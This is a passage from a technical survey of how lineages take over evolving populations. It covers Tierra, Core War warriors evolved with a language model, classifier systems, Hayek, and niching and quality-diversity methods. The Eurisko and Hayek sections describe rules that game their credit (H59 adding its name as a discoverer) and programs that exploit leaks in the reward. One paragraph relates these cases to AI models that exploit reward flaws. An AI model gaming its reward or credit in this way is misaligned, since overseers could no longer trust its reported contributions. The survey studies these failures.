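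Replicators can also depend on each other without merging. Ray divided the ancestor by hand into two overlapping programs of 46 and 64 instructions. Neither could reproduce alone, but they formed a stable pair in which each used code that only the other had. He did not know whether such pairs ever evolve by themselves.

One of the 2024 soups is an example closer to absorption. It used a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself into the first position of the partner program. Replicators that copied whole programs soon appeared and built on this one-byte replicator. A record of individual bytes would show that the earlier replicator had become part of the later one, though a family tree of whole programs might record that a better rival had replaced it.

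When one program receives code from another, researchers have to say whether they are tracing the recipient, the donor, or each piece of code separately, as with crossover in genetic programming.

### Digital Red Queen

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors compete in one shared memory. The memory has no write protection, so a warrior can place an instruction in a rival's path that ends any process that runs it. The last warrior still running wins.

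*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve warriors. The warriors fought in a shared memory of 8,000 cells, for up to 80,000 steps per battle. At each step, the simulated computer runs one instruction for each warrior, so a warrior that starts many processes gets no extra processor time. But it is harder to kill, because a rival has to stop every process. Warriors with many processes tended to do best.

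The scoring rewards both survival and killing. In a battle between two warriors, the system gives out two points evenly over the battle and divides them among the warriors still alive. If one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. A warrior that kills its rival therefore gets the points the rival would otherwise have received. Unlike in Tierra, the experimenters reward killing directly.

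Each run of Digital Red Queen starts with one warrior and goes through a series of rounds. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, writes and edits new warriors. A method called MAP-Elites keeps the best one found for each of many kinds of behaviour. The warrior that does best against the champions of earlier rounds, which stay unchanged, becomes the next champion.

Kumar and colleagues first tried a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 89 percent of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior could win. But the evolved warriors were specialists, and on average each beat or tied with only 28 percent of the human-written ones.

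They then made 96 runs of many rounds, each started from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. Champions from later rounds won or tied more often, and their results became more similar across the 96 runs. Their code stayed about as varied as before, as measured with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content.

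Similar behaviour arose separately in different runs, not through one lineage taking over. The 96 runs had different founders and did not compete for places or compute, so a champion in one could not replace a champion in another.

Each round's search starts with all the earlier champions, so the next champion may descend from any of them. The sequence of champions within one run is therefore not necessarily a lineage, although Kumar and colleagues call it one.

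The convergence is also weak. Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs, and their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Part of it may come from how they measured behaviour. Two warriors that each win 30 percent of their battles can have the same result against as few as 40 percent of opponents, but two that each win 90 percent must have the same result against at least 80 percent, even if they fight in completely different ways. Measured similarity is therefore likely to rise somewhat whenever warriors get better.

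Training each new warrior against up to ten earlier champions, instead of only the latest, reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among sets of three warriors by 77 percent. AlphaStar's league also kept old players to reduce this kind of cycling.

### Lasting dominance or turnover

A lineage that has taken over may hold its position indefinitely or soon lose it to one of its own descendants. To study this, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a measure called evolutionary activity, which gives each type of program a counter that rises for as long as the type survives. Researchers can compare these counters with those from a "shadow" population, which has the same births and deaths except that the programs that reproduce or die are picked at random. A type counts as significant only if it lasts longer than chance would explain. Few new types reach that level if one type dominates permanently,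 but new types keep reaching it if turnover continues.

The evidence from the systems above is less direct. Ray made several long runs of Tierra in which program length gave no automatic advantage. Programs of 80 to 89 instructions dominated for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion steps. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within 1 or 2 million steps. After that, one or two lengths would dominate for a long time, followed by a period in which none did. Ray never saw the populations return to short programs.

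Christoph Adami measured how long types of program lasted in Tierra. Newman and Palmer report in *Models of Extinction* that the lifetimes roughly followed a power law, so most types disappeared quickly and a few lasted extremely long. If every type had a constant 10 percent chance of disappearing in each period, only about 1 in 38,000 would survive 100 periods. Under a power law, survival to 100 periods might be only ten times rarer than survival to 10. A few very persistent types are therefore normal in such a system. Newman and Palmer add that the longest lifetimes were rarer than the power law predicts, perhaps because the runs ended too soon to record them.

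The 2024 experiments produced both patterns. On a grid of programs for the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues often saw several takeovers in a row. The first replicators, which usually coexisted in several variants, copied themselves by a roundabout method. They were then displaced by replicators that used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory. On a grid of Forth programs, one replicator quickly took over the grid, but its descendants later diverged and no single program dominated.

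In other versions, the early winners stayed dominant. With the Intel 8080 instruction set, replicators of only two bytes filled the memory, and the team never saw a more elaborate one evolve. In one of the Forth versions, very short replicators also tended to be stable, while longer ones kept changing. One likely reason is that almost any mutation breaks a very short program, so few of its altered copies survive to compete with it.

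## Learning systems in which rules compete for credit

Some learning programs consist of many small rules that work on a task together. Each program keeps a score for every rule, called its credit, and raises it when the rule appears to have helped. Rules with more credit run more often or produce more offspring. It is hard to work out how much each rule contributed to a shared result, a problem known as credit assignment. If the credit assignment method makes systematic mistakes, rules can spread without being useful.

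### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began work in 1976 on Eurisko, a program that looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying to generalize any operation that has often succeeded. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another or create a new one.

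Each concept in Eurisko had a Worth between 0 and 1,000 and a record of who or what had created it. When several heuristics were relevant to a task, the program could favour those with higher Worth.

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reports that H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. The reason was unclear until monitoring showed that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture had high worth.

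Lenat found this kind of exploit particularly hard to prevent because the rules could change all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rules could not change.

H59 gained credit by its own action, but it seized credit from the real discoverers only if they received less as a result. Lenat doesn't say whether the rules listed as discoverers shared the credit or each received it in full.

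Eurisko was also good at finding loopholes in its tasks. Its fleets won the 1981 and 1982 national tournaments of the war game Traveller. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew.

The evidence for H59 is thin. Lenat describes the rule in one paragraph, without printing it or counting how often similar rules appeared. Johnson (1984), who had interviewed Lenat, gives a slightly different version in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, in which the rule searched for the concepts with the highest Worth and inserted its own name as their creator. Lenat also intervened in the selection during the Traveller runs, deleting rules he disliked and rewarding others about every 12 hours.

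Few people saw Eurisko running, and Lenat kept its code private. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*, White_Flame reports finding the files in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another user later got the program to run with almost no changes, so researchers may now be able to check whether such rules arise again.

### Payments in the bucket brigade

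In John Holland's classifier systems, which date from the 1970s, rules pass credit to one another. Each rule has a condition and an action, written with the symbols 0, 1 and #. In a condition, # is a wildcard, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. A rule can respond to the outside world or to a message from another rule, so rules can act in chains.

In *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull and Kovacs describe how a rule's credit, called its strength, affects both which rules run and which reproduce. Rules that match the situation compete by bidding their strength multiplied by a small constant and by the share of the rule's condition that is not wildcards. A genetic algorithm then picks parents with probability proportional to strength, and their offspring usually replace weak rules.

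Holland (1985) compares each rule to a middleman. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules whose messages it responded to and receives payment from any rule that responds to its message. The outside reward goes to the last rule in the chain. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire.

Suppose that rule A triggers B, B triggers C, and C's action earns a reward of 40. All three start with a strength of 80, contain no wildcards and bid one eighth of their strength. A responds to the outside world, so no other rule receives its payment. In the first run, A and B each pay 10 and receive 10, while C pays 10 and receives 40:

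| Strength after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Run 1 | 80 | 80 | 110 |
| Run 2 | 80 | 83.8 | 136.3 |
| Run 3 | 80.5 | 90.3 | 159.2 |
| Many runs | 320 | 320 | 320 |

The benefit moves back one rule per run, reaching B in the second run and A in the third. Strengths stop changing when every rule receives as much as it gives up. Each rule then bids 40, and A is as strong as C even though A never receives the reward directly.

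If a fourth rule, D, also sends a message that matches C's condition, then in the simplest version C splits its payment equally among its suppliers. B and D would get 20 each, even if C would have acted without D.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, see a basic flaw in classifier systems. Many rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can earn reward by being active at the right moment even if its action makes the result worse. They note that classifier systems rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable.

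### How overgeneral rules crowd out accurate ones

An overgeneral rule has a condition so broad that its action is right in some of the situations it matches and wrong in others. Suppose that a system has to choose left or right in two equally common situations:

| Situation | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (easy) | 1,000 | 0 |
| 11 (hard) | 0 | 300 |

This example assumes that a rule's strength equals the average reward it receives and that wildcards don't affect bids. The rule "1#: left" applies in both situations. It receives 1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its strength is 500. The strength of the accurate rule "11: right" is only 300. The overgeneral rule therefore tends to win in situation 11, where it is always wrong. It also becomes a parent five times for every three times the accurate rule does, so its descendants can eventually replace the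 accurate rule.

This can happen only if the rewards are uneven. If the easy situation makes up a fraction f of cases, the overgeneral rule is stronger when

f × (reward in the easy situation) > (reward in the hard situation).

With equal rewards this is impossible, because f is less than one. *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* likewise traces such rules to biases in the reward function, and calls the rules the Achilles' heel of strength-based systems. The bias can be unintentional. For example, some classifier systems reduce credit at each step back from the reward, so correct rules that act early receive less than those that act late.

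A classifier system needs many different rules to cover all situations, so takeover by one rule's descendants is a failure even if that rule is the best. Standard genetic algorithms make this problem worse. Bull and Kovacs describe a 1989 model by Smith and Valenzuela-Rendon in which a standard genetic algorithm could not keep the full set of rules needed for three simple logic tasks. When similar rules had to share their rewards, the algorithm kept full sets on two of the three.

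### Rewarding accuracy in XCS

In 1995, Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system in which a rule's fitness depends on how accurately it predicts its reward. A rule that always earns 300 and predicts 300 can be fitter than one whose reward averages 500 but varies unpredictably. Holland's first working system, from 1978, used a similar measure, but he later replaced it with strength.

Bull and Kovacs set out how XCS updates a rule with prediction p after a payoff P:

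1. Move its estimated error, ε, a fixed fraction of the way towards |P − p|.
2. Move p the same fraction of the way towards P.
3. Set its accuracy to 1 if ε is below a tolerance ε₀, and otherwise to α(ε₀/ε)ᵛ, where α and ν are constants.
4. Divide this by the total accuracy of all the rules that matched the situation and proposed the same action.
5. Move the rule's fitness towards the result.

In the example, "1#: left" predicts about 500 and is wrong by about 500 every time. With ε₀ = 10, α = 0.1 and ν = 5, its accuracy is 0.1 × (10/500)⁵, or about 3 in 10 billion. The rule "11: right" predicts 300 correctly and has an accuracy of 1.

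The rule "11: left" also has an accuracy of 1 if it predicts zero. XCS keeps such rules because they help it avoid bad actions. To choose an action, it averages the predictions for each one, weighted by the rules' fitness. In situation 11, the expected reward is therefore close to zero for left and 300 for right.

XCS also picks parents only from the rules that match the current situation and propose the same action, so a high reward in one situation doesn't give a rule more offspring at the expense of rules for other situations. It deletes rules from the whole population, but is more likely to delete them from the more crowded of these sets, to keep space for all of them.

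In a mathematical model by Bull, fitness based on how accurately a rule predicts rewards always selected against an incorrect rule, while fitness based on unshared rewards sometimes favoured it. XCS, which bases fitness on accuracy, has also found optimal solutions to several standard test problems. Another remedy is to make rules share their rewards. ZCS, a simpler system that Wilson introduced in 1994, does this and can also perform optimally on some test problems, though it is sensitive to its settings.

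### Property rights in Hayek

Baum and Durdanovic kept payments as the basis of credit but changed who could receive them. Their system, Hayek, consists of many small programs, each with its own supply of money. It works through repeated auctions:

1. Each program simulates its actions and calculates a value for the state they would lead to. It bids that value or all its money, whichever is less.
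2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction.
3. The new winner alone acts on the world. It receives any outside reward that results, as well as the winning bid in the next auction.

The current winner in effect owns the world until the next auction. If three programs win in turn with bids of b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the last earns a reward R, their net gains are, in order, b₂ − b₁, b₃ − b₂ and R − b₃. These add up to R − b₁, because payments between programs cancel out. The first bid leaves the system, so the group can gain money only from the outside reward.

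In Hayek, programs with enough money create mutated copies of themselves, give the copies their starting money and take a share of the copies' profits. Hayek removes a program if its money falls below its starting amount. It also charges a small tax for every instruction a program runs, which favours programs that use less compute.

The main test was a puzzle in which the system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks. It could move one block at a time, using three other stacks, and got a reward only if it completed the copy and declared that it had finished. Some versions included a built-in function that counted how many blocks were correct, starting from the bottom.

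| Method | Counting function | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek | Yes | Virtually all 100-block stacks; almost 90% of 200-block stacks in the best run |
| Hayek | No | Stacks of about 50 blocks |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | Stacks of up to about 8 blocks |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | No | Stacks of 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming | Various versions | 80% of 4-block stacks and 30% of 5-block stacks |

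Baum and Durdanovic ran the other methods themselves, so specialists might have got better results from them. But they tested those methods on an easier version of the task, which did not require detecting when it was complete. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes an earlier Hayek that could solve stacks of any size, but only with extra rewards for partial progress.

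With the counting function, Hayek evolved three kinds of program. A few removed wrong blocks, about a thousand added blocks, and others declared the copy finished. Hundreds of programs could act in sequence before any reward arrived. All the programs descended from random ones that one hand-written program, Seed, had created.

### Removing Hayek's safeguards

Normally, an owner can keep the world by bidding highest, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Baum and Durdanovic removed this protection by choosing winners at random, with probabilities proportional to their bids. An owner bidding 90 against a single rival bidding 10 would then lose the world one time in ten and receive only 10 for it. Under this rule, Hayek never solved stacks of more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

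Baum and Durdanovic also gave new programs money from outside the system in some runs, and more than once a bug in the code created money by accident. Each time, the system quickly evolved to exploit the new source, and cooperation on the task disappeared. When the tax was too high, money drained away and the population collapsed to essentially random programs. They report no scores or number of runs for these cases, so the evidence is weaker than for the random auctions.

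These failures show that when credit assignment leaks, selection can favour rules that exploit the leak, even if no rule represents a goal of gaining resources. Neither the condition nor the action in the rule "1#: left" refers to credit. H59 did alter a credit record, much as Tierra's hyper-parasites redirected a rival's processor, but it needed only an instruction to add its name to that record. The selection process favoured rules whose credit rose, regardless of why it rose.

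This doesn't show that such rules would seek resources in other systems. H59's instruction would have no effect in a system without a list of discoverers. Only separate evidence can show whether current AI models that exploit flaws in their rewards have learned a similarly narrow habit or a more general tendency.

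## Niching methods that keep competing lineages alive

Classifier systems can keep many kinds of rule by making similar rules share their rewards. This is an example of niching, which changes which members of a population compete with each other so that a weaker group can survive alongside a stronger one. A niche is a region of the search space, or a kind of behaviour, whose members compete mainly with each other.

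According to *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism* (2018), a niching method must be able to keep several different solutions forever, or for a time that grows exponentially with population size. A method that only slows a takeover doesn't meet this strict definition. Most niching methods protect variety of code or behaviour, so members of different niches may still descend from one founder.

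### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced in 1987, reduces a member's score when the population contains others like it:

shared score of x = f(x) / [sum of sh(x, y) over every member y, including x itself].

Here f(x) is the ordinary score. In *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Sudholt (2018) gives the usual form of sh as 1 − (d/σ)^α if the distance d between x and y is less than σ, and zero otherwise. An identical member therefore counts as one. The experimenter chooses the distance measure, the niche size σ and the exponent α, which is usually 1.

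Suppose that a problem has two peaks, with scores of 10 and 5, and that each of 90 members sits on top of one of them. The peaks are more than σ apart, so members share only with others on the same peak:

| Members on the high and low peaks | Shared score, high peak | Shared score, low peak |
|---|---|---|
| 45 and 45 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 60 and 30 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 80 and 10 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The population settles at 60 and 30, where members of both groups have the same shared score. If parents reproduce in proportion to shared score, the population reaches this split in one generation on average, because the shared scores on each peak add up to the peak's height. The chance that all 90 offspring come from the high peak is (2/3)⁹⁰, or about 1 in 7 million billion per generation. Without sharing, a population that started at 45 and 45 would have an expected count of less than one on the low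 peak after seven generations.

Sharing can't protect a niche that is too poor to support several members. If the low peak had a height of 0.1 instead of 5, it would get an average of only 0.9 of the 90 places in the first generation, and about 41 percent of the time it would get none.

It also does nothing to preserve rival families on the same peak. Drift would leave one family in the group of 60 after about 120 generations, and one in the group of 30 after about 60 generations. The population would then have two solutions and at most two lineages, however many founders it began with.

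### Crowding

Crowding controls which members are replaced instead of adjusting their scores. In its original form, from the 1970s, a new member replaces the most similar one in a small random sample of the population. Restricted tournament selection, a later version, makes the replacement only if the new member scores at least as well.

Deterministic crowding protects ancestry more directly than the other methods in this section. It compares each offspring with its parent and keeps the better one. Without crossover, only a founder's own descendants can replace it, so every lineage survives indefinitely with exactly one member.

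But compute can never move to a more promising lineage. Forty-five neural networks under this rule would be much like the independent networks that researchers use as a baseline for population-based training. The separate lineages may also all arrive at the same solution.

Probabilistic crowding sometimes lets the worse of a parent and its offspring win. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2018) explains that this low selection pressure is meant to help weaker niches survive. Each competitor's chance of winning is proportional to its score, so an offspring with 30 points beats a parent with 29 only 51 percent of the time. Selection this weak makes it hard for a lineage to improve at all.

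### Proofs on a problem with two solutions

Sudholt surveys proofs about how well these methods perform on the simple problem TwoMax. Each member is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two best solutions are therefore all ones and all zeros, which differ in every bit. Each version of the algorithm picks a random parent and flips each bit with probability 1/n, but the versions differ in which members they keep.

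| Method | Population size | Does it find both solutions in a practical time? |
|---|---|---|
| No niching | Much smaller than n/ln n | Almost never |
| No exact duplicates | Much smaller than √n | Almost never |
| No two members with the same score | Any practical size | Almost never |
| Deterministic crowding | 2 | 50% of the time |
| Deterministic crowding | 10 | 99.8% of the time |
| Fitness sharing | 2 | Less than 50% of the time |
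| Fitness sharing | 3 or more | Yes |
| Clearing | At least n²/4 | Yes |

Banning duplicates fails because near-duplicates take over instead. Once the population contains the all-zeros string, it can fill up with strings that have a single 1 and score almost as well.

Clearing is a harsher form of sharing in which the best member of each niche keeps its full score and the rest get zero. Since the rest all score the same, they can drift across a region of poor solutions to another peak. The proof that this works requires a large population, with 225 members for strings of only 30 bits.

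In the proof for fitness sharing, the population may start entirely on one side. It climbs towards the nearer solution until so many members crowd the top that sharing favours those further away. Sharing then pushes the lowest-scoring member back down, and it eventually climbs the other side. The population keeps both solutions, but they may descend from the same founder.

Sharing can even make a population discard its best solutions when each generation has many offspring. Suppose n = 30 and both members of a population of two have found the same solution. They produce four exact copies and two offspring that are one bit worse. After sharing, the six perfect strings score 3.814 each and the two worse ones score 3.816 each, so the worse ones become the next generation.

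*Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2022) summarizes similar results on TwoMax, where sharing, clearing and deterministic crowding do surprisingly well, while probabilistic crowding and the two bans do badly. TwoMax is very regular, though, and Sudholt notes that the analysis of fitness sharing depends on the actual fitness scores, whereas clearing also works when the two slopes differ.

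### Speciation in NEAT

NEAT, which Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), evolves a neural network's wiring as well as its weights. It starts with very simple networks and occasionally adds a connection or a node. A new part usually lowers the network's score at first, because the weights around it need several generations to adjust. If the network had to compete with the whole population, it would normally die out before the weights had adjusted.

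NEAT therefore divides the population into species of similar networks. Every new connection gets a number, which descendants inherit unchanged, so the algorithm can tell which connections two networks have in common. The distance between them is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W.

Some connections exist in only one of the two networks. E is the number of these that are newer than every connection in the other network, and D is the number of the rest. W is the average difference in weight across the connections both networks have, and N is the number of connections in the larger network, or 1 if both networks are small.

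In most of the experiments, c₁ and c₂ were 1, c₃ was 0.4, and networks more than 3 apart belonged to different species. Suppose two small networks differ by 0.5 on average in their shared weights. Adding a node to one of them creates two new connections, which gives a distance of 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2. One more connection raises the distance to 3.2, which is enough to start a new species.

Each network's score is divided by the number of networks in its species, and a species gets offspring in proportion to the sum of these divided scores, which is its average score. A large species therefore has no advantage over a small one. New structures compete mainly with each other until their weights have improved.

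Stanley and Miikkulainen tested the parts of NEAT on a simulated cart that has to balance two poles:

| Version | Networks tested before success (average) | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0 |
| Random starting structures, with species | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random starting structures, without species | 25,600 | 25% |

Most of the sevenfold slowdown between the first and last rows already appears in the middle row, which still has species, so it can't all be attributed to removing speciation. The version without species had to start from random structures, because otherwise no new structure would have survived. With 20 runs per version, the difference between one failure and five could also be due to chance. The results therefore mainly support the claim that speciation lets the search start from small structures.

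NEAT doesn't preserve the original lineages. In a run that Stanley and Miikkulainen describe, all the networks belonged to one species for about the first five generations, so nothing kept the founders' lineages apart. That species died out in generation 21 of 29. NEAT also stops a species from reproducing if its best score hasn't improved for 15 generations, and in the rare cases when the whole population stagnates, it lets only the top two species reproduce.

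### Islands and migration

Island models split a population into groups that seldom exchange members. They need no measure of distance between members, and for a while they preserve every kind of variety, including variety of ancestry. The MF-PBT groups that copied networks at different intervals were an example.

Alba and Luque, in *Growth Curves and Takeover Time in Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms* (2004), measured how long this protection lasts. They arranged eight islands of 512 members in a one-way ring, put a single best member on one island, and used tournaments of two with no mutation or crossover. The table gives the number of generations before its copies filled all eight islands:

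| Generations between migrations | 1 migrant | 8 migrants | 64 migrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 34 | 20 |
| 4 | 72 | 42 | 36 |
| 16 | 123 | 118 | 116 |
| 64 | 457 | 454 | 452 |

Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 15 generations for a single population of the same total size. With rare migration, nearly all of the extra time is spent waiting for the next migration. The best member needs seven moves to reach the last island, which take 7 × 64 = 448 generations, so only a few generations of the total are spent filling that island. The number of migrants hardly matters at this interval because the sending island already consists of copies of the best member.

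In an island model, takeover time grows roughly in proportion to the migration interval. Islands delay takeover but don't prevent it, unless migration stops and the islands become independent runs.

Some takeover between islands is useful. Sudholt describes a problem in which the search must make a series of choices, and any wrong choice leads to a dead end. Suppose there are ten choices, each with an even chance of going wrong, and eight islands. If the islands never communicate, the chance that at least one gets every choice right is about 0.8 percent. If a successful island replaces the others after each choice, the search fails only when all eight go wrong on the same choice, and it succeeds about 96 percent of the time. In the actual proof, islands with well-timed migration solve the problem in a practical time, while isolated islands and one large population almost always need exponential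 time.

How islands are connected also affects the search. *Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima* (2018) analyzes a problem on which all the islands reach the best solution sooner when connected in a ring than when every island is connected to every other. Islands are also used in program search with language models, for example in *TurboEvolve* (2026).

### Implicit sharing and merged models

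Implicit sharing also avoids a distance measure. It treats each test like one of the limited resources in Avida, so a member earns less for passing a test that many others pass. Suppose nine programs all pass the same 60 tests, and a tenth passes 20 tests that none of the nine pass. The tenth program is far behind by total score. But if each test is worth one point, split equally among the programs that pass it, the nine get 60/9 ≈ 6.7 points each and the tenth gets 20.

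This protects variety of behaviour, as lexicase selection tends to do through a different mechanism. It does not protect a program that passes the same tests as the others by an unusual method, even if that method would be a better starting point for later improvements.

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduced M2N2, a method from Sakana AI that uses implicit sharing to evolve merged neural networks. Merging combines the weights of two trained models without further gradient descent. M2N2 chooses a random point in the list of weights and mixes the two models in different proportions before and after it. It picks the first parent by shared score and tends to pick a second that does well where the first does badly, a preference called attraction.

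In the main language-model experiment, they merged a model that was good at school mathematics with one that was good at a simulated shopping task. Every method tested 1,000 merged models per run, and the scores are averages over three runs:

| Method | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Genetic algorithm without sharing | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
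| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |

The ordinary genetic algorithm's population collapsed to essentially one solution. M2N2 kept models with different strengths for longer, and attraction, its method of pairing models with complementary strengths, explains little of its lead. Its merged model was still a compromise, since the original mathematics model scored 74.2 on mathematics and zero on shopping.

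The population began with two models, and each merged model had two parents. After a few rounds of merging, most members probably descended from both original models, so sharing preserved different skills rather than separate lineages.

Abrantes and colleagues also varied the strength of competition while evolving small networks to recognize handwritten digits. With weaker competition for each image, the networks improved faster at first but ended up with lower accuracy. Reducing the population had a similar effect. With an ordinary genetic algorithm, the population soon lost the ability to label some images that at least one network had labelled correctly before.

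### A test against premature convergence

Niching doesn't always beat simpler remedies. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, evolved prompts for language models by deleting tokens from them. Their basic genetic algorithm often converged too early, so they tried several changes on one task, in which GPT-2 predicted star ratings for reviews:

- choosing parents at random, to lower selection pressure;
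- choosing parents at random and also banning repeated changes to the same token;
- temporarily enlarging the population to let in weaker prompts;
- replacing the whole population with mutated offspring after five generations without progress;
- fitness sharing.

The restarts in the fourth item worked best. Most of the other versions made little progress between 4,000 and 10,000 prompts, and fitness sharing was slow. Wang and colleagues preferred a simpler rule called regularized evolution, in which only new offspring compete for places, so even the best parent is removed. Both this rule and the restarts remove old members regardless of score.

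This is weak evidence against fitness sharing in general. The results are averages over three starting prompts on a single task, and the niches were very small. Two prompts shared their scores only if they differed by fewer than two deleted tokens, but each mutation deleted between one and four. Three quarters of offspring therefore did not share scores with their parent, and a single family could spread over many niches without a penalty. Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that sharing was sensitive to the scale of the scores.

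In *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties* (2026), language models wrote test problems for optimization algorithms. Fitness sharing, with the distance between problems based on their measured features, increased the variety of these problems, most clearly with GPT-5 nano.

### What niching costs

A poor choice of distance measure or niche size can undo most of the benefit of niching. *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2015) warns that fitness sharing needs careful adjustment because it combines scores and distances, which have no natural relation. Niches that are too small each protect a slight variation on the same solution, while niches that are too large make different solutions share fitness as if they were alike.

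A population can score well even when a few lineages have taken it over. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), one distance measure produced a population descended from only a few starting prompts, although its scores were comparable to those of a more varied one. Tracking ancestry may reveal takeover earlier. Hernandez and colleagues report, from informal experience, that the variety of ancestry in the first few generations helped them judge whether they had set up fitness sharing correctly.

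Niching also spends compute on weaker members. In the example with two peaks, a third of the budget goes to solutions that are half as good, which is wasted unless the low peak later leads to something better. On a problem with only one peak, ten lineages under deterministic crowding all make the same climb, using roughly ten times the compute that one lineage would need. Gustafson's lineage selection also increased the error on parity and curve-fitting problems.

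Fitness sharing requires comparing every pair of members. A population of 90 has 4,005 pairs, and one of 1,000 has almost 500,000. These comparisons add little to the running time if testing a member takes hours, but they can take up most of it when the tests are quick. Deterministic crowding needs only one comparison per offspring.

None of these methods stops one member of a population from seizing another's compute, because they control only which members reproduce or survive. For example, an experimenter could reserve part of Tierra's memory for each type of program, but a hyper-parasite could still capture the processor of any parasite that called its code.

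## Quality-diversity archives and the ancestry of what they hold

Niching methods such as fitness sharing still reward progress towards a goal, while novelty search ignores the goal and rewards only new behaviour. Quality-diversity search, which grew out of novelty search, keeps an archive of the best solution for each of many kinds of behaviour. An archive can hold hundreds of different behaviours that all descend from one starting member.

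### Novelty search and the deceptive maze

A problem is deceptive if rewarding progress leads the search away from the solution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) built such a problem from a maze. A small neural network steers a simulated robot, using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. The ordinary score measures how close the robot ends up to the goal in a straight line. A robot stuck in a dead end next to the goal can therefore score better than one partway along the correct route.

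Novelty search instead scores a robot by how far it ends from the places where others have ended:

novelty of x = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k.

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest end positions, taken from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were unusually novel. If k is 3 and the distances to them are 2, 3 and 4, the novelty is 3. The algorithm uses reaching the goal only as a stopping condition.

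| What selection rewards | Medium maze, runs solved (of 40) | Hard maze, runs solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| New end positions | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 | 4 |

All three versions used NEAT, which divides the population into species of similar networks, so that division was not enough to avoid the dead ends. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports results from a harder series of mazes. Search guided by the ordinary score never solved the most deceptive maze in 100 runs, while novelty search solved it 48 times and surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from what recent trends predict, solved it 67 times.

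Mazes suit novelty search because their walls limit where a robot can end up. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could reach new places by wandering off. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for search guided by the ordinary score. How behaviour is described also matters. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

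Novelty search also worked on a less constrained task, in which a network had to make a two-legged robot walk. Over 50 runs, the best robots walked 4.04 metres on average with novelty search and 2.88 metres when selection rewarded distance.

### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail, brings the score back but uses it only for comparisons between similar solutions. The user chooses a score and a few descriptors, which are measurements of what a solution is like or how it behaves. For walking robots, the score might be speed and the descriptors height and weight. In Digital Red Queen, one descriptor was the share of memory that a warrior touched, as *DEI* (2026) explains. Dividing each descriptor into ranges produces a grid of cells, and the algorithm fills it as follows:

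1. Create random solutions, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its solution.
3. Test the copy. Its descriptors may put it in a different cell from its parent.
4. If that cell is empty, store the copy there. If not, replace the holder only if the copy scores higher.
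5. Repeat from step 2.

Coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the number that could be filled. Some cells may be impossible to fill, so Mouret and Clune use the number of cells that any run of any method has filled as the total. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) define the QD score as the sum of the best scores in all the cells, with empty cells counting as zero. It rises when the search fills a new cell or improves an old one.

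### How one family can fill every cell

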